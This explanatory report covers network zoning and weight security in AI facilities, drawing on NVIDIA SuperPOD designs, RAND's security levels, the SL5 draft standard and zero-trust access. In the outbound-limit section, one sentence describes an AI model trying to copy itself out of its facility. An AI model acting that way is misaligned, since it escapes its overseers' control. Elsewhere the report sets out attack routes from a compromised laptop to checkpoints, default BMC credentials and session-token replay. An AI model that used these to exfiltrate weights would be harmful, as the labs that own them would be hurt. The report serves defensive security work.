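# Network zoning in AI facilities: separating training, storage, management and corporate networks

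## The networks inside an AI facility

An AI facility is a data center, or part of one, that trains and runs large AI models on thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. One network connects the accelerators to each other, others lead to storage or let operators control the hardware, and an ordinary office network handles staff email and documents. Network zoning means deciding which of these systems belong together and what traffic may pass between the groups. Much of the concern is that someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behavior. Weights are stored as files, so an intruder with access can copy them.

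A *zone* is a group of systems with the same security requirements and an enforced *boundary* around it, such as a firewall that blocks all traffic except what its rules permit. A *conduit* is a permitted and controlled connection between two zones, such as a rule that lets researchers' laptops open terminal sessions on one particular server. A *bridge* is a system or account with access to two zones, which an attacker can use to move from one to the other. Operators install many bridges on purpose because some work requires access to more than one zone. *Lateral movement* is an attacker's progress from the first compromised system to others. Designers disagree about how best to stop it. Some would isolate every system that handles the model weights, some would check every request regardless of which network it comes from, and some would divide the facility into zones by function and control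 each connection between them.

NVIDIA, which makes most AI accelerators, publishes detailed plans for such facilities. In its plan for the DGX SuperPOD with B300 servers, NVIDIA (2025) describes a full-size cluster of 576 servers with eight GPUs each (4,608 GPUs) and says it uses the same architecture for its own model research. The design is for one organization with many users, and NVIDIA does not support dividing the cluster among tenants who distrust each other. The customer owns the machines and runs them day to day. Large AI companies also build clusters to their own designs, so the SuperPOD illustrates this type of facility, but a particular laboratory's cluster may differ.

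### The compute and storage fabrics

Training spreads one model over many GPUs, which must constantly exchange partial results over a network called the *compute fabric*. In the B300 SuperPOD, this network uses InfiniBand, a high-speed alternative to Ethernet, and runs at 800 gigabits per second. NVIDIA connects GPUs in matching positions in different servers to the same switches, so traffic between them crosses only one switch within a block of 72 servers. Running jobs need this fabric, but people have no reason to log in over it.

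The *storage fabric* connects the servers to a shared file system. Servers use it to read training data and to write *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the model's weights, often with the optimizer state that a job needs in order to resume. NVIDIA says checkpoints can be terabytes in size and that training stops while the servers write them, so it recommends a write speed at least half the read speed. Its lower guideline for the full cluster is 320 gigabytes per second, enough to save a two-terabyte checkpoint in about six seconds. The file system gives "a shared view of an organization's data to all nodes". This is convenient for training, but it means that file permissions, rather than network separation, have to keep one researcher's job from accessing another team's checkpoints.

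A second, slower store holds home directories, logs and scratch files. It sits on the in-band management network, described next, and customers often supply it from file servers they already run. A file server that also holds office documents would connect the corporate network to the management network from the first day.

### The management networks and the control plane

Servers need looking after in two different conditions: when they are running and when they are not.

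The *in-band management network* serves running machines. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists its uses as provisioning servers, moving data, internet access and the services that users must reach. Researchers use it to reach Slurm, which queues batch jobs and assigns them to servers, and Kubernetes, which places and restarts software packaged in containers. It also carries outbound traffic to code repositories, data sources and NVIDIA's online software catalog. Administrators, researchers and automated jobs therefore all use the same network.

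The *out-of-band management network* works even when a server's operating system has crashed or has not been installed yet. It connects to the *baseboard management controller*, or BMC, a small computer on the server's board that can power-cycle, reinstall or reflash the server. Each B300 server has three BMCs, one for the machine itself and one on each of its two network processor cards, so a full cluster has 1,728. The management ports of switches, storage devices and rack power units are also on this network. Administrators and their tools need access to it, but NVIDIA sees no case in which an ordinary user would. Keeping ordinary users off it makes sense because, as NVIDIA warns in its security material, an intruder who controls a BMC gains a lasting foothold that may be impossible to detect.

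These two management networks share hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the networking chapter of the B300 architecture, both run over a common physical Ethernet, and two technologies keep them apart:

- VXLAN wraps each packet in an outer packet with a segment number, so that many virtual networks can use the same switches and cables.
- EVPN is the protocol by which the switches exchange lists of which addresses belong to which segment and where to find them.

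The parts list gives the out-of-band network 69 small switches of its own. The BMCs plug into these switches, which connect to the central switches of the in-band network. NVIDIA writes in one place that BMCs "should be physically isolated from users" and in another that logical separation secures them. The wiring matches the second description. Switch configuration keeps the networks separate, so anyone who can change that configuration can remove the separation. Whether this is secure enough depends in large part on how vulnerable BMCs are.

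The *control plane* is the software that decides what runs where, together with its consoles and interfaces. In the SuperPOD it occupies seven servers, whose connections NVIDIA's *Management Servers* gives:

| Servers | Task | Networks joined |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Base Command Manager, which installs and administers the cluster | in-band and out-of-band |
| 3 | Kubernetes management | in-band and storage |
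| 2 | Slurm login | in-band and storage |

All seven also have a port on the out-of-band network for their own hardware management, so each is a bridge by the definition above. This seems unavoidable, since a program that reinstalls servers has to reach both the BMC and the operating system. The Slurm login servers deserve more attention than their small number suggests, because researchers log in to them directly. The machines most exposed to ordinary users therefore also connect to the storage that holds the checkpoints.

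### The corporate network and the customer's firewall

The *corporate network* holds staff laptops, email, chat, office software and the associated accounts. It lies outside the SuperPOD, across a boundary NVIDIA calls the customer edge. NVIDIA recommends at least two links at this edge, each of 100 gigabits per second, for internet traffic and access from the corporate network. Routers on both sides use BGP, the standard protocol for announcing which addresses a router can deliver to. The SuperPOD announces routes for its in-band and out-of-band segments.

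If a route exists and no filter blocks it, an office laptop can send packets to any BMC whose address its user knows, although the route doesn't grant a login. NVIDIA's description of the edge covers links, optics and routing, but not filtering rules. The customer is responsible for those rules, which involve roughly four decisions.

Researchers need access to the Slurm login servers and the Kubernetes services. The firewall can block them from everything else on the in-band network, including the servers that run Base Command Manager.

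The rule for the BMCs should be far stricter. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B300* advises an isolated, dedicated management network or a separate firewalled subnet, with a separate VLAN (a virtual network on shared switches) for customers who have no dedicated network. The factory username and password are both "admin", and the guide cautions customers to change this login before they connect the BMC to an unsecured network. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* lists the ports that a firewall must open for BMC administration, including those for the web interface, the older IPMI control protocol and a remote console. The customer has to decide which machines can reach these ports, and it would be defensible to allow a handful of administrators' machines but not the whole corporate address range.

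Traffic between the in-band and out-of-band management networks needs its own rule. In NVIDIA's design, the switches inside the cluster use VXLAN to separate the two networks, but the customer's router receives routes to both. If that router keeps the routes in one table and doesn't filter traffic, it can forward packets from the in-band network to the out-of-band network.

*Egress* is the traffic that leaves a zone. The cluster needs an outward path to fetch software and data from outside. At full speed, the two recommended links move 25 gigabytes per second, so a two-terabyte checkpoint could leave in 80 seconds. A real transfer would be slower, but the links have too much capacity to prevent theft, so that protection has to come from a rule limiting destinations or volumes.

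In a related design for the larger GB200 and GB300 systems, NVIDIA's *Networking Planning and Design* gives the storage and compute networks non-routable addresses and keeps storage in a separate routing table. Outsiders cannot address the storage directly and would have to go through a machine connected to both the storage network and an outside one.

In NVIDIA's 2026 plan for the newer Rubin NVL8 servers, customers now provide a separate out-of-band uplink "for management purposes only", according to the company's *Network Fabrics* for that generation. This makes it easier to put a dedicated firewall in front of the BMCs. The SuperPOD still announces routes to both segments, so customers still have to build the firewall themselves.

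### Power and cooling controls

A building management system controls the pumps, valves, breakers and cooling units. It is a form of *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment, and facilities staff traditionally kept it separate from IT. Liquid-cooled accelerators have led to the two being connected. For the GB200 generation, NVIDIA (2025) asks customers to link the building management system to the edge of the SuperPOD, which also announces routes to the building management system.

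According to NVIDIA, when the cluster's management software detects a leak at rack level, it shuts off the output of the rack's power shelf and notifies the building system, which opens the rack's circuit breakers and closes its liquid valves. The messages pass through a server that the customer provides, and NVIDIA recommends a firewall and encryption for that server. These protections matter because someone who could forge a leak notice could turn off a rack without accessing any GPU server.

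A later design, described in NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide*, lets IT systems request changes to cooling temperatures as well as the isolation of a rack's power or liquid. The building system makes the final decision, and NVIDIA urges the system's operators to check each request against preset limits. These checks are a good defense against an absurd temperature but probably less effective against a false isolation request, which contains no number to check and which NVIDIA expects the building system to carry out.

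### Where intruders start, and what they want

Phishing uses deceptive messages to make someone run a program or give up a password. People read messages on laptops and phones rather than on GPU servers, so a successful attack usually gives the attacker a foothold on the corporate network, often with access to the victim's signed-in browser sessions.

Phishing is one of several ways attackers get into a network. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting software flaws, which ranked ahead of stolen credentials for the first time. Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) puts credential abuse at 13%. These figures cover all industries and may not fit AI companies well. Verizon also found that social engineering on mobile devices succeeded 40% more often than before, so deceiving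 people remains a way in. The laptop is a reasonable starting point for an analysis, as long as the analysis also considers other entry points.

From there, an attacker may want different things. The weights are on the storage fabric and in the memory of the GPU servers. Code, including the training methods that make a company's models better or cheaper, is in repositories that staff use all day from the corporate network. An attacker who wants computing time needs only the scheduler. A saboteur could alter training code, or shut machines down through the BMCs or building controls. Some potential attackers are states. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, cites the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who says that spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

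Code and weights can be stored separately, as an intrusion at OpenAI in July 2026 shows. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that independent security researchers found a flaw in Discourse, the outside service that hosts OpenAI's community forum, and took sign-in tokens from its server. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT, which gave the researchers a way to read a private code repository and propose changes to it. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Mint that the repository holds algorithmic secrets and is not thought to hold weights. OpenAI acknowledged "limited reads". A firewall between the office network and the cluster would not have stopped the researchers, because they got in through employees' accounts and never had to cross from one network to the other.

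### A small example facility

The SuperPOD has too many parts to trace an attack through by hand, but a facility with eight parts is enough to show the problem. This smaller facility has a researcher's laptop, a notebook server (where the researcher writes and runs code in a browser), a scheduler, a group of GPU nodes, checkpoint storage, a BMC network, a build runner that turns source code into installable software, and a monitoring server. The laptop is on the corporate network. The notebook server, scheduler, build runner and monitoring server are on the in-band network. Each connection below runs from the system that opens it to the system that accepts it.

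| No. | From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laptop | Notebook server | Write and run code in a browser |
| 2 | Laptop | Scheduler | Submit training jobs |
| 3 | Laptop | Build runner | Start a build by submitting a code change |
| 4 | Laptop | Monitoring server | View dashboards |
| 5 | Notebook server | Checkpoint storage | Open checkpoints for analysis |
| 6 | Scheduler | GPU nodes | Start and stop jobs |
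| 7 | GPU nodes | Checkpoint storage | Load and save checkpoints |
| 8 | Build runner | GPU nodes | Install new software |
| 9 | Monitoring server | GPU nodes | Collect performance data |
| 10 | Monitoring server | BMC network | Read temperatures and power use |
| 11 | BMC network | GPU nodes | Power-cycle and reinstall servers |

The table lists no connection from the laptop to checkpoint storage. Suppose an attacker takes over the laptop, including the researcher's browser sessions and login keys.

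**Laptop → notebook server → checkpoint storage (connections 1 and 5).** The attacker opens the notebook page in the researcher's existing session. The server runs any command its user types, so the attacker lists the checkpoint folder and reads a file from it. The attacker can then copy the file out through the browser or over the in-band network's internet connection.

**Laptop → scheduler → GPU nodes → checkpoint storage (connections 2, 6 and 7).** The attacker submits a short job with the researcher's key. The scheduler places it on a GPU node, where it runs with the researcher's permissions. GPU nodes have to read checkpoints to resume training, so this job can read them too. In a real SuperPOD the route could be a step shorter, because the Slurm login servers have their own storage connection.

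Neither route depends on a software flaw, and each step would look much like ordinary work in the logs. File permissions limit what the attacker can take. If this researcher cannot read the most valuable checkpoint, the attacker gets only the less valuable ones and must find another account for the rest. The list also includes longer routes through the build runner or the monitoring server, and in a facility with thousands of systems, only a program could list every route.

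The operator can close the first route by removing connection 5, if researchers will accept doing their analysis some other way. Removing connection 7 would close the second route but also stop training, so the operator has to keep that connection and control who may submit jobs, which checkpoints a job may read, and where the GPU nodes may send data.

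## The case for isolated enclaves

In the example facility, an attacker with one researcher's laptop reached the checkpoints by two routes without exploiting any software flaws. People who favor isolation expect any facility with such routes to lose its weights eventually. Patches, passwords and permissions stop many attackers, but software has flaws its makers haven't found, employees give up credentials, and a well-funded attacker can keep trying for years. Supporters of isolation would therefore put the weights in an *enclave*, a zone with very few, tightly restricted connections to the outside. An attacker might still take over a laptop, an account or even a server in the enclave, but would have no practical way to get the weights out.

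*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It concludes that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. One of its examples is OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic and had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years. Attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so RAND assumes that a capable state has several unreported ones ready to use at any time.

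Weights also suit isolation better than most secrets do. They are very large, which makes them slow to copy, and most people who use a model never need to read its weight files.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attacker that each should withstand. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Where the weights are | What separates them from other networks |
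|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in ordinary cloud data centers | A commercial firewall |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | On servers, never on laptops | Access only from the internal network or through an encrypted tunnel into it |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | In a few central locations, on dedicated machines | Interfaces that make copying difficult |
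| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | In a physically separate setup | Specialized hardware at every connection and a hardware cap on total output |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | On a completely isolated network, or in tamperproof modules that cannot output weights | For the isolated network, no outside connection and at most 50 GB a month leaving by any means |

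The largest change for researchers comes at SL3, where they can no longer open the weights as a file. RAND offers three substitutes. Researchers can call functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes text and returns the model's answer. They can run any code on a server that limits output, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. They can also work without such limits in a closed room, on a network with no outside connection, if they carry no storage devices in or out. Reviewing functions for the first option is harder than it sounds because a function that returns one weight at a time can look harmless, but someone who calls it often enough can collect them all. RAND would also limit output-capped access to 100 people, direct access in the closed room to 50 and permission to make copies to 20.

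At SL4, the bandwidth cap applies to every connection and no longer depends on software. A cable with limited bandwidth could enforce it. Requests pass through simple chips that cannot run arbitrary code, so an attacker has little to take over. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet these requirements, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach for anyone.

Besides isolation, RAND's scheme calls for identity-based access under zero trust from SL1 upward. The higher levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed about them. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

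### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into something a laboratory could build. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) present the group's first draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. They want laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so this version mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion.

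The proposed facility belongs to a laboratory that has nearly automated its own research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The design therefore contains no public-facing systems. A company that also sold access to the same model would have to serve it from somewhere else, and a thief could target that copy.

The outer zone is the *SL5 Network*, which is *air-gapped*, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, including city offices, over encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Every machine on the network, including researchers' terminals, must be in a hardened room without wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Outside data enters through a physically separate staging area, where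 software screens it for attacks and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

Inside this network are the *Weight Enclaves*, which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, for training, for running the model or for studying its internals. Four rules apply to them:

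- Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run. This rules out notebooks and other tools in which researchers write and run code interactively.
- Each enclave must be in a single physical facility. Whether it needs its own rack, room or building is an open question in the draft.
- No network link may join two enclaves directly. Transfers too large for the outbound limit travel on encrypted physical media.
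- Hardware must limit the rate at which data can leave.

Thiergart and colleagues also describe the enclaves as air-gapped, but their design allows code to enter and requests and answers to pass. Each enclave therefore has conduits to the rest of the SL5 Network, so the outbound limit is essential.

Under these rules, the laptop in the example facility would lose all four of its connections, because it is on the corporate network, which the air gap separates from everything else. Researchers would use terminals in hardened rooms instead. The notebook server could no longer open checkpoints, which would close the first route. GPU nodes would still read checkpoints, but an attacker who took over a researcher's terminal could submit only signed jobs, and anything those jobs sent out would be subject to the limit. The attacker's best remaining options would be to get malicious code signed, hide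 an attack in incoming data or recruit an insider.

The rule on signed code also depends on hardware that laboratories cannot yet buy. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to check every program and to keep its memory closed to the server around it, even if an attacker controls that server, but on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips these protections rely on the server's main processor. An attacker could also combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

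### The arithmetic of an outbound limit

The minimum time needed to steal a file over a network is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave:

time = size / rate

Transferring a 2 TB checkpoint out would take about 18.5 days at 10 Mb/s, compared with 80 seconds over the SuperPOD's two edge links, which together carry 200 Gb/s.

The thief may not need all 2 TB, however. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. If the checkpoint stores 16 bits per weight and contains nothing else, the rounded copy is 500 GB. The checkpoint may also contain optimizer state, which a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need.

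| Outbound limit | Full 2 TB | 500 GB rounded copy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Gb/s | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| 25 kb/s | 20 years | 5 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's example for SL4, which allows data equal to 5% of the weights' size to leave each year. RAND advises designers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size, since a fraction of the weights might already be dangerous and thieves may find further ways to reduce how much they need to take. Here that would be 200 GB, which would take less than two days to transfer at 10 Mb/s. A theft that began on Friday evening would finish on Sunday afternoon, so the limit helps only if someone is watching the traffic over the weekend.

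Limits on individual users can also add up to more than designers intend. RAND's example for SL3 is a quota of 1 GB a month for each of up to 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove 600 GB a year, enough to take the rounded copy in ten months.

A hard cap works even if nobody detects the theft. It would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself out, a threat that Thiergart and colleagues intend to address more directly in later versions. But they say the weights must be much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Otherwise, a laboratory needs other controls.

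Whether the condition holds depends on what the enclave is for. At about six bytes per English word, 25 kb/s carries roughly 500 words per second for the whole facility. That may be enough for a research team that needs only summaries and measurements, but it is far too little for a popular chat service, and possibly for thousands of AI agents doing research. Compressing the text would help somewhat. These differences in need probably explain part of what RAND calls a heated debate among its experts. Some thought output limits would barely affect legitimate work, while others expected the limits to harm it severely and provide little protection.

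Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The enclave can remove the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, combine results before releasing them, or host the systems that need the most data. A powerful model inside could also send only a short plan to weaker models outside, which would carry out the experiment. They don't specify a limit on outgoing data, which should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

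Anthropic has used a milder version of the idea since May 2025, when it introduced egress bandwidth controls as part of ASL-3, its stricter tier of protections for more capable models.

### What isolation costs

Air gaps can fail. RAND cites the security firm ESET, which counted 17 malware families that crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. An attacker can also disrupt an important service and wait for staff to plug in a connected device to repair it. One expert told RAND that classified networks had about 300 unintended communications with the outside per year, which operators find by running exfiltration tests. Leaks through sound or radio emissions are usually too slow to carry the weights, but they can carry an encryption key. These failures weaken the claim that no route leads out. They weaken the case for output limits less, because most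 of the accidental routes are slow, although a large USB drive can move a lot of data quickly.

The rule against links between enclaves may be the most burdensome. If a company's largest training run needs more accelerators than one site can power, several sites have to exchange model updates as they train. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their draft. They make only one suggestion, which they call speculative, that sites train separately by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scored attempts) and exchange updates once a day on physical media. If each update were 2 TB, a daily delivery would average 185 Mb/s. This is many times faster than a 10 Mb/s limit but less than a thousandth of the 800 Gb/s speed of the SuperPOD's compute fabric, so the training method would have to tolerate long gaps between updates.

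The deliveries would create their own risk, since people would regularly carry drives with valuable contents out of the enclave. RAND's version of SL5 probably wouldn't allow them, because it limits storage devices to a hundredth of the size of the weights and all transfers to a total of 50 GB a month. Thiergart and colleagues may relax their rule if someone can show that long-distance encrypted links withstand state attackers, and they list this among their main open questions.

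Isolation would also slow researchers' daily work. RAND observes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights and would not meet the requirements of any of its three SL3 options. To examine a model in a Weight Enclave, a researcher would have to write the experiment, wait for it to be tested and signed, run it and receive a small output, then repeat the process after finding a mistake.

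Thiergart (2025, *Security*), who leads the task force, accepted much of this objection in a May 2025 talk. She said that the strict separation of information typical of secret US government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies, and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center. The draft addresses the second problem by extending the SL5 Network to city offices. It partly addresses the first by letting researchers and AI models run unreviewed code in confined environments outside the enclaves. The burden would then fall mainly on researchers who need the protected weights themselves, while others would keep much of their freedom to experiment.

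At the time of the talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3", with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. Her estimate is now more than a year old and was her own impression from working with the companies, which do not publish such information. She also said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that laboratories on their default path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

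### Research knowledge outside the enclave

An enclave for weights does little to protect the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report published in July, examines what it would take to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who stole the latest methods could skip years of work.

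This knowledge is in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of it fits into a few lines of code or a short conversation, which is too small for an output limit to stop. Even at 25 kb/s, a 10 KB file of training code would leave in about three seconds. A limit of this kind around the weights would not have affected the researchers who read OpenAI's private code repository in July 2026.

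Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal research insights. The experts they consulted saw a serious risk that any class of attacker, including amateurs, could succeed by approaching employees or exploiting their carelessness. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing information, people and systems so that few employees know a complete method. They propose five levels of protection for insights, parallel to the five for weights. The upper two could require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on travel and communication. They expect these restrictions to hurt productivity more than those for weights, because they would affect everyone who talks about research rather than the few who handle one large file.

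Defenders of enclaves can reply that weights still deserve priority, because a thief who has them can run the model at once, whereas one who has only the methods still needs data, computing power and time to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organization might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Thiergart and colleagues aim higher and count research and software among the assets that SL5 should protect. Their design protects these assets with an air gap around the whole SL5 Network, so researchers would have to work on sensitive methods in its hardened rooms even if they never handled the weights.

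## The case for zero-trust access

An air gap keeps outsiders off a network, but it doesn't limit what someone can do after getting onto it. Advocates of *zero trust* start from this problem. In a conventional company network, a laptop inside the firewall can reach internal services that a stranger on the internet cannot, because of where the laptop is connected. An attacker who takes over the laptop gets the same access. Under zero trust, the company authorizes each request based on who is asking, from which device and in what circumstances. Location can be one of those circumstances, but it isn't enough on its own to grant access, so a request from the office faces the same checks as one from a café.

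### Google after Operation Aurora

On January 12, 2010, Google disclosed that attackers had stolen intellectual property from it. Ellis (2019) reports in *9 Years After* that the same campaign, Operation Aurora, targeted at least 20 organizations. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, notes that the attack was attributed to the Chinese government and concedes that Google's own design was at fault, because anyone who got past its strong perimeter defenses had wide access inside.

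Google responded by rebuilding how its staff reach internal applications, under the name BeyondCorp. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security and go to the cloud* (Saltonstall, 2017) dates the start to 2010. Until then, remote employees used a VPN, an encrypted tunnel that puts a laptop on the company network, and access was all or nothing. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) sets out the aim of eliminating the privileged internal network and moving corporate applications to the internet.

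This required Google to know the condition of every device. At first, Google gave certificates only to devices it trusted, which was simple but meant a device was either trusted or not (Google, 2019). It later sorted devices into tiers and set a minimum tier for each application. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. Mismatched records for a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of their work. Osborn and colleagues believe that BeyondCorp substantially improved Google's security, but they don't report how many attacks it stopped.

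### NIST's version

The US standards agency NIST turned the idea into a general design. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, also called SP 800-207, divide the work among three components:

- The *policy engine* decides whether to grant access, using the company's rules and data about the user, the device and current threats.
- The *policy administrator* carries out the decision by issuing credentials for the session and ordering the connection opened or closed.
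- The *policy enforcement point* is the gateway that the traffic passes through. It connects the two sides, monitors the connection and can cut it.

Rose and colleagues compare the gateway to an airport checkpoint. Everyone in the boarding area has passed the same screening, and nobody checks them again as they walk around. The larger the area behind the checkpoint, the more damage one wrong decision to admit someone can do, so designers should place each gateway as close as possible to what it protects.

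In the example facility, a single gateway in front of the whole cluster would check the researcher on the way in but not the notebook server's later request to read a checkpoint. A gateway in front of checkpoint storage would check that request, since NIST's rules apply to software as well as people.

NIST defines zero trust in terms of decisions per request, but its principles are less strict about timing. They allow decisions per session and accept an evaluation of the requester made "sometime recently". NIST's *Architecture and Builds* also describes zero trust as a set of principles, with no technical specification to comply with. Two companies can therefore both claim to follow zero trust while checking very different things.

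### One researcher's request

Suppose the example facility puts its notebook server behind a proxy of the kind that Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp Part III*, describe at Google. With NIST's components added, a request would go like this:

1. The researcher opens the notebook page, and the browser connects to the proxy, which is the enforcement point. The notebook server accepts connections only from the proxy.
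2. The laptop presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. If the key is in a security chip, an attacker cannot copy it to another machine.
3. The researcher signs in through the *identity provider*, the service that manages staff accounts, with a password and a second factor such as a tap on a phone.
4. The policy engine looks up the laptop's tier in the device inventory. For a high tier, Google might require an encrypted disk, working management software and the latest security patches. A valid certificate is not enough.
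5. The policy engine applies the rules. A company-wide rule might bar low-tier devices from all research systems, and a rule for this server might admit only one team.
6. The proxy opens an encrypted session to the notebook server and logs the user, the device and the decision. It removes the researcher's sign-in credential before forwarding the request, so an attacker who controls the notebook server cannot collect credentials there and replay them through the proxy.

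The session covers only this service. To submit a job, the researcher needs a new approval to use the scheduler, which the policy engine may refuse. The session ends when the researcher finishes, reaches the time limit or fails to sign in again when asked.

Terminal access is harder to fit into this sequence. SSH, the standard protocol for remote terminals, can identify the user but has no built-in way to identify the device. Google wraps SSH inside a web connection so that the proxy can check the device when the connection opens. After that, the proxy carries an encrypted stream and cannot see which commands the user types. Google also checks remote desktop sessions only once, because routing all their traffic through the proxy would add too much delay. A researcher who keeps a terminal open all day may therefore be checked only once, in the morning, unless the company limits how long a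 session can last.

### What a thief would get

A thief who steals a researcher's locked laptop has the device key but not the researcher's sign-in, and disk encryption protects the files. When the researcher reports the loss, Google can block all access from the laptop. Osborn and colleagues say such changes usually reach the gateways in under a second, although some data sources take several minutes. An unlocked laptop with open sessions is more dangerous, because the thief can use those sessions until they expire or someone reports the theft. Google limits this risk by giving its most trusted devices the shortest-lived credentials and asking their users more often to prove they are present.

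A stolen password is much less useful to a thief. Signing in from the thief's own computer fails at step 2 because that computer lacks the device key, and a second factor would be another obstacle. The protection weakens if a company lets staff sign in from personal devices through a web portal. Rose and colleagues warn that such a portal reveals little about the device, so a thief who also tricks the researcher into approving the second factor may get in.

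After the researcher signs in, the browser holds a session token, a string that it sends with later requests in place of the password. A thief who copies a valid token needs neither the password nor the second factor, because the researcher has already supplied both. The thief's access then depends on whether the service also requires the device key. Google's proxy checks the laptop's key separately from the user's credentials, so a token copied to another computer should produce only a refusal page. If a service accepts the token alone, the thief can reach everything in that session until the token expires or the company revokes it. The tokens that independent researchers took from OpenAI's forum host in July 2026 worked without the employees' laptops.

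Google's 2016 design had a gap here too. Phones used an identifier supplied by the operating system instead of a certificate, and they lacked the protection of a key stored in a security chip.

### OpenAI's mixed design in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is an unusually detailed public account of how a leading laboratory combined zero-trust ideas with network controls in its research clusters. It describes the clusters as of June 2024, so it is best read as a historical example.

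The clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Researchers signed in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which applied extra checks when a login or token looked risky. They reached the research environment over a VPN, a method Google had dropped for its own staff. In Kubernetes, role-based rules limited what each user could do, and other policies restricted each container's privileges and network access. Outbound traffic was blocked by default, except to listed destinations. Private links connected the clusters to storage and other cloud services without crossing the internet, so fewer destinations had to be listed.

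At OpenAI, several people had to approve a request to open the storage that held the model weights, and the permission expired after a set period. OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to handle these grants, and used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that would serve a user's purpose. Rose and colleagues had warned in 2020 that attackers might trick automated tools into granting access. GPT-4 could only propose a role, and people decided whether to grant it.

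Expiring permissions address a weakness of ordinary accounts, which keep their access even when nobody is using it. If a researcher needs a checkpoint for two weeks a year, an attacker who takes over the researcher's laptop on a random day has about a 4% chance of finding the permission active. A patient attacker could wait for the next grant or request one in the researcher's name, so the protection depends heavily on how carefully approvers check requests. OpenAI does not say how long grants lasted or how many people held them. It reports that internal teams and an outside consultancy tested the environment, but gives no results.

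OpenAI describes outbound rules for internet destinations, but no limit, such as RAND's output caps, on data that returned through the VPN to a researcher's own laptop.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) had explained why the company did not choose an air gap. Models are useful mainly when people can send them requests, and researchers need weights on working clusters to develop new models. OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term and preferred flexible isolation, in which the most sensitive workloads can run cut off from the internet. Rose and colleagues likewise consider access from a single connected terminal too restrictive in most cases, but they wrote for civilian, unclassified systems, and the weights of a leading model may be an exception.

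### The checks as a target

Critics object that zero trust centralizes control over access. An attacker who controls the policy administrator can open connections that the rules forbid, and one who controls the identity provider can sign in as anyone. Even read access to the rules helps an attacker, because they show which accounts are worth stealing. An outage is also dangerous because, as Rose and colleagues point out, no resource can connect to another without the policy administrator's permission.

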